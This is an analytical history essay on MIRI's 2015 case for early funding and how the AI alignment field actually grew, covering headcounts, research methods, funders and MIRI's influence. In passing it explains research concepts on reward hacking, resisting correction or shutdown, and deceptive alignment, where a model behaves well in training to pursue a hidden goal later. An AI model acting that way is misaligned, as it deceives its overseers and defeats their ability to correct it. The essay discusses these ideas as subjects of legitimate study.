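A team of six or even twenty can matter a great deal if hundreds of other researchers take up its problems, and Soares was counting on that in 2015. His argument required that the field was about to grow, that its methods were still unsettled, and that MIRI could influence them. The field did grow, and its methods stayed unsettled for about two more years. MIRI's influence is more doubtful. MIRI gave the field some of its central ideas and several of its people, but most researchers adopted methods that MIRI had chosen not to pursue.

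### How large the field became

Soares said that fewer than five people were working full-time on alignment in mid-2014. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) estimates the equivalent of about 600 full-time staff in technical AI safety research and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. The technical figure is the sum of estimates for 68 active organisations, including university groups, company safety teams and firms that test AI models.

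Soares counted only people working on one narrow problem, while the 2025 list includes people who study how to trick a chatbot into breaking its rules. Commenters said the list undercounted some groups and overcounted others. A researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI said it had about 18 technical staff, not the 10 listed, and that many Chinese groups were missing. A member of a Cambridge centre thought perhaps a quarter of the 25 people listed there belonged in the count.

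The list probably undercounts company staff the most. It includes 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, but *Have we already lost?* (2026) judges that Anthropic now takes a clear majority of the field's talent, weighted by skill. Still, no plausible correction would make the hundredfold increase modest.

Most of this growth came after about 2020. The field's earlier size is uncertain because *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* gives each organisation the same headcount for every year it existed, which inflates the early totals. But the field was clearly still small in 2015 and for several years after, so a few well-placed people could greatly influence the field that later arrivals joined.

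### How the methods settled

In December 2015 Elon Musk and Sam Altman, who had both recommended *Superintelligence*, launched OpenAI, a nonprofit laboratory that aimed to build general AI and share it openly. Over the next eighteen months a small group of researchers, many of them at OpenAI or Google, worked out an approach to safety that most of the field later followed.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a June 2016 paper by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah, Jacob Steinhardt, Paul Christiano and two others, described five problems that might lead a learning system to cause accidents. Its running example was a cleaning robot, which might knock over a vase because that is the quickest way to clean, or hide a mess from its own camera because it is rewarded for seeing none. The other three problems were how to supervise a system when people cannot check everything it does, how to let it explore without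 breaking things, and how to keep it reliable in surroundings unlike those it was trained in. A machine-learning researcher could start experiments on any of the five with existing tools.

Stuart Russell opened the Center for Human-Compatible AI that August. He wanted machines to be unsure what people want and to learn it from their behavior. DeepMind, Google's London laboratory, was also recruiting safety researchers, including Viktoriya Krakovna, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute.

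In June 2017, Christiano, Amodei and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences". In their method, a person watches two short clips of a system's behaviour and picks the better one. A separate neural network learns to predict these choices, and the system learns to behave in ways the network predicts the person would prefer. After about 900 comparisons, a simulated robot had learned to do backflips, although nobody had written a formula for a good backflip. OpenAI later used the technique to turn language models into helpful assistants, including ChatGPT.

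Soares had feared that the new interest might go entirely to drones and driverless cars, but some of it went to the problem of giving a machine goals that nobody can write down. That problem was in the long-term half of the 2015 research priorities, and learning from preferences is a direct attempt to solve it. The researchers, however, worked on existing systems and hoped their methods would carry over to far more capable ones. Soares had contrasted long-term theory with short-term engineering, and in his post he did not consider that work on existing systems might be aimed at long-term problems.

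Richard Ngo, a former DeepMind engineer who now works on agent foundations, attributes much of this approach's success to Open Philanthropy. In *What just happened?*, a 2026 series on the history of alignment, he notes that in 2017 it gave OpenAI $30 million, eight times what it gave MIRI. Daniel Dewey, one of its programme officers, explained that year that agent foundations "has not gained much support among AI researchers" and so would attract few newcomers. Ngo saw this as deferring to people who did not yet take the danger seriously. Open Philanthropy also had close ties to OpenAI. It disclosed at the time that Amodei and Christiano, who both worked there by then, were its technical advisers and shared a house with its director, Holden Karnofsky.

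Ngo admits that he has a stake in this argument as an agent foundations researcher, and the argument probably overstates the grants' effect. DeepMind and Google did not need Open Philanthropy's money. Deep learning was also improving quickly, and anyone who worked on it could get results within weeks, which was not possible with theories of idealised agents. The grants probably sped up a change that was already under way.

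The dates support Soares on one point. A group that waited until 2018 to expand would have found the main approach already in place, with laboratories and funders behind it. MIRI was already present in 2015, but it had decided to leave work on present-day systems to others.

### What the field took from MIRI

MIRI had its largest effect before the 2015 appeal. Open Philanthropy wrote that early conversations with MIRI's staff contributed to its decision to investigate AI risk, which later became one of its focus areas. It also said that MIRI had written in depth about the value alignment problem as early as 2001, when very few others paid the problem much attention. Open Philanthropy's advisers and decision-makers generally agreed that MIRI deserved some money in recognition of this.

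Some of MIRI's vocabulary spread too. A corrigible machine lets people correct it or switch it off even when its goals give it a reason to resist. Soares and his colleagues presented a paper on the idea, "Corrigibility", at a leading AI conference in January 2015. In 2016, Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong, a MIRI associate at Oxford, published "Safely Interruptible Agents", on the same kind of problem. Researchers at Berkeley proposed another solution, and MIRI described Russell's new centre as an institute for studying "corrigibility and other AI safety issues". Within two years, people outside MIRI had taken up one of its problems, as Soares had hoped.

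"Risks from Learned Optimization", a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger, MIRI's Scott Garrabrant and three others, had more influence. Training selects a model for behaving well, but the model may be pursuing a different goal from the one its makers rewarded. A capable enough model might then behave well during training just so that it can keep its goal and act on it later. The paper called this "deceptive alignment", and researchers at several companies have since run experiments to look for it. The paper took a kind of worry that MIRI had long had about idealised agents and applied it to neural networks. According to Ngo, the idea that trained systems could have goals of their own has become so familiar that people forget how new it was. The paper is also weakly linked to the 2015 fundraiser, since Garrabrant was the one full-time researcher the fundraiser may have helped MIRI hire that year.

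MIRI researchers also went on to work elsewhere, Hubinger at Anthropic, Andrew Critch at Russell's centre and Ryan Carey at Oxford. Christiano and Jan Leike had both written papers with MIRI researchers before they co-wrote the paper on learning from preferences. MIRI could fairly claim to have helped educate some of the people who set the field's methods, though they did not learn those methods from MIRI.

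In August 2015 MIRI wrote that it "would love to have organizational competitors", and it hoped to persuade mathematics and computer science groups to take on more alignment work. Other organisations did enter the field, but few of their researchers followed MIRI's own programme. Of about 620 technical staff counted in *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, eight work at organisations classed under agent foundations.

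### Open Philanthropy's review

The most thorough outside test of MIRI's research came in 2016, when Open Philanthropy was deciding how much to give. MIRI submitted five results from the previous eighteen months that it considered among its best. Open Philanthropy had asked it to favour work by newer staff, to show what an additional researcher might contribute. Two of Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers read each of the four written papers. Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven professors and a graduate student. The fifth result was logical induction, which MIRI had not yet written up and wanted to keep confidential, so only Dewey and Christiano assessed it. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda.

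The reviewers mostly found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". One paper, on a theorem-proving system that reasons about itself, was a clear exception. Overall, the funder compared the output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. It concluded that MIRI had made limited progress and, tentatively, that the agenda had little potential to reduce the danger compared with other research it might fund. It also believed that MIRI's undiplomatic communication had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of alignment, the field MIRI wanted to build.

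The four advisers were Christiano, Steinhardt, Olah and Amodei, who had all co-written "Concrete Problems". They were as well qualified as anyone to judge safety research, but they had just committed themselves in print to a different approach. Christiano, who had thought about these problems longest, tended to be the most favourable to MIRI.

Soares replied mainly that he doubted anyone could align very advanced AI without new techniques on firmer theoretical foundations than present-day machine learning, so MIRI worked on the biggest gaps in the theory. Readers who think current techniques are enough have much less reason to value that work. MIRI had also predicted that reviewers would be unimpressed unless they had time for a long exchange. The prediction came true, but this doesn't count in MIRI's favour, because MIRI said it would probably happen whether or not the research was good.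 The prediction also weakens the claim that MIRI was well placed to lead, since a group that needs months to explain its work to sympathetic experts will have trouble directing a field.

One commenter was worried enough by the review to bet $1,000 that Open Philanthropy's next assessment would be no better. He lost the bet after the positive 2017 report on logical induction, but few researchers outside MIRI changed what they worked on.

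MIRI did try to move closer to machine learning, but it was evidently much better at its own kind of mathematics than at the work the field was turning to. In May 2016 it announced a second agenda, led by Jessica Taylor, on aligning advanced systems descended from current methods. The agenda stressed limiting the damage from a system's errors and specifying what people value. MIRI, which graded its own progress each year, had expected "modest" progress in both areas. It recorded "limited" progress in one and "weak-to-modest" in the other, partly because the work was at an early stage and partly because staff had spent so long writing papers. It rated its progress on logical uncertainty that year "sizable". Taylor had left by July 2017.

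MIRI had raised money in 2015 partly on the promise of influencing an academic conversation. In November 2018 it pulled back further and largely withdrew from that conversation by making most new research "nondisclosed-by-default", which meant results would stay inside MIRI unless it decided to release them. It worried that its insights might help others build more powerful AI, and it wanted its researchers to think freely and spend less time on explanation. Those are respectable reasons, but the policy meant that other researchers could not adopt the methods MIRI kept private.

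### A case for giving later

Owen Cotton-Barratt had seen the timing differently from Soares. Around 2013 or 2014, he thought AI safety should first engage with mainstream AI researchers and grow into an academic field. MIRI's abstract work might matter eventually, but it seemed less urgent to him. In late 2016 he gave MIRI his annual donation, though he still wasn't convinced that its agenda was the right one.

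Others in the field were now building its academic side, and they were short of people more than money, whereas MIRI had just missed a fundraising target. He guessed that this made the case for supporting MIRI 5 to 20 times stronger for someone giving money than for someone giving labour. He also thought the comparison with a graduate student was unfair, because framing a problem for the first time is often harder than solving it. Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's former director and by then at Open Philanthropy, donated for very similar reasons.

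On this view, a dollar given to MIRI could become more valuable as the field grew, because MIRI became a neglected part of a larger portfolio. Soares had assumed that new money in the field would make MIRI's work easier to fund. Cotton-Barratt's order of events fits the record better on one point, because engagement with machine learning set the field's direction. But MIRI put much of its later money into the engineering programme that began in 2017, so the record is only a weak test of whether funding theory late was a good use of money.

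### Later judgements

In January 2024, MIRI described the field as "mostly working on topics orthogonal to the core difficulties" or as assuming those difficulties away. It said that it had made little progress too. If that judgement is right, the outcome Soares wanted to prevent happened despite MIRI's early start.

Others are more hopeful about the methods that became dominant. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) argues that models have become more aligned as they have become more capable, by several measures, though not fast enough to match the rising stakes. MIRI was worried about systems smarter than people, and these measures describe existing systems, so the finding does not quite contradict MIRI. One early contributor to agent foundations, commenting on *What just happened?*, called it "an extremely fun field of math/philosophy" with little connection to the AI that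 companies now build. Another reader replied to a similar doubt that hardly anyone has seriously tried to find a physics-like theory of intelligence.

Yudkowsky has since called it "a huge, huge mistake" that people did not spend more on alignment "when it was small and weird and unproven". He added that no amount of later spending could repair the damage, a stronger version of Soares's 2015 argument. Ngo quotes the remark but is unsure which years Yudkowsky had in mind.

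Wei Dai, a cryptocurrency pioneer who had criticised MIRI's strategy since 2004, doubts that more money would have helped. He thinks MIRI would have used a larger grant in 2016 to pursue its old plan of building a self-improving "Friendly AI" itself with a small team. Ngo replies that the plan began with solving the theory, so it failed without doing much harm. MIRI's known work from those years supports Ngo, since it consisted of mathematics and software experiments. Dai's broader complaint, which is harder to answer, is that early AI safety advocates should have stressed that the problem might be impossible to solve in time without a long pause in AI development. MIRI began to argue this publicly only in the 2020s.

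### Publicity and the rival laboratories

In July 2015 MIRI told its supporters that much of the field's momentum could "plausibly be traced back" to early summits, blogs and research. The same history can also be used to criticize MIRI, because Yudkowsky introduced Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, the founders of DeepMind, to the investor Peter Thiel at an event that MIRI co-hosted. Sebastian Mallaby, who interviewed Thiel for a book on DeepMind, reports that Yudkowsky's endorsement "meant a lot", though a partner of Thiel's then pushed through the investment in DeepMind. When Altman proposed OpenAI to Musk, he wrote that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so someone other than Google should do it first.

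Safety-minded researchers then helped OpenAI move faster. In *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, henryaj quotes an account of Amodei pushing to use all ten thousand chips of a new supercomputer on a single language model, while colleagues preferred to scale up gradually. Amodei later left to found Anthropic, which also builds frontier models. In the second part of *What just happened?*, Ngo argues that alignment researchers did so much to advance AI that the distinction between alignment and capabilities research lost most of its meaning.

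A commenter on Dai's *Relitigating the race to build friendly AI* (2025) separates MIRI's plan to build an AI from its loud warnings about the danger. The commenter argues that Hassabis probably did not found DeepMind to beat MIRI, but that the warnings also advertised how powerful such AI could be. In the commenter's view, they plausibly hastened its arrival and also helped create the alignment field. That seems about right. Legg and Hassabis already wanted to build general AI and might well have found another investor. MIRI's link to OpenAI is stronger, but Bostrom's book and the Future of Life Institute were also part of it. In his post, Soares wanted to steer growing interest in AI risk toward the right research, but he gave no weight to the chance that this interest would lead more companies to race to build general AI.

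### The opening in 2023

The post also implied that there would be one period when early effort counted most. MIRI later found another, after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022 and policymakers and the public began listening to warnings they had mostly ignored. Yudkowsky's March 2023 article in *Time*, calling for a worldwide halt to large training runs, was the magazine's most-read page for a week. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of deep learning, spoke publicly about the danger, and the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. At a Senate forum that Malo Bourgon attended for MIRI, Majority Leader Chuck Schumer opened by asking the guests how likely they thought doomsday was.

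MIRI had not expected so much interest, and it had given up most of its public outreach a decade earlier. The number of people doing non-technical work grew from about 100 in 2022 to 500 in 2025, which suggests that there was a real opportunity and that many others took it too. MIRI's early start helped because Yudkowsky had been giving public warnings for two decades by the time a mass audience wanted to hear them. But the 2015 donations had paid mostly for mathematics rather than for those warnings.

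One MIRI staff member disagreed with putting policy first. In a note to the January 2024 announcement, they argued that research was still MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term, and that MIRI should help regulators write safety standards and try to persuade decision-makers inside the AI companies.
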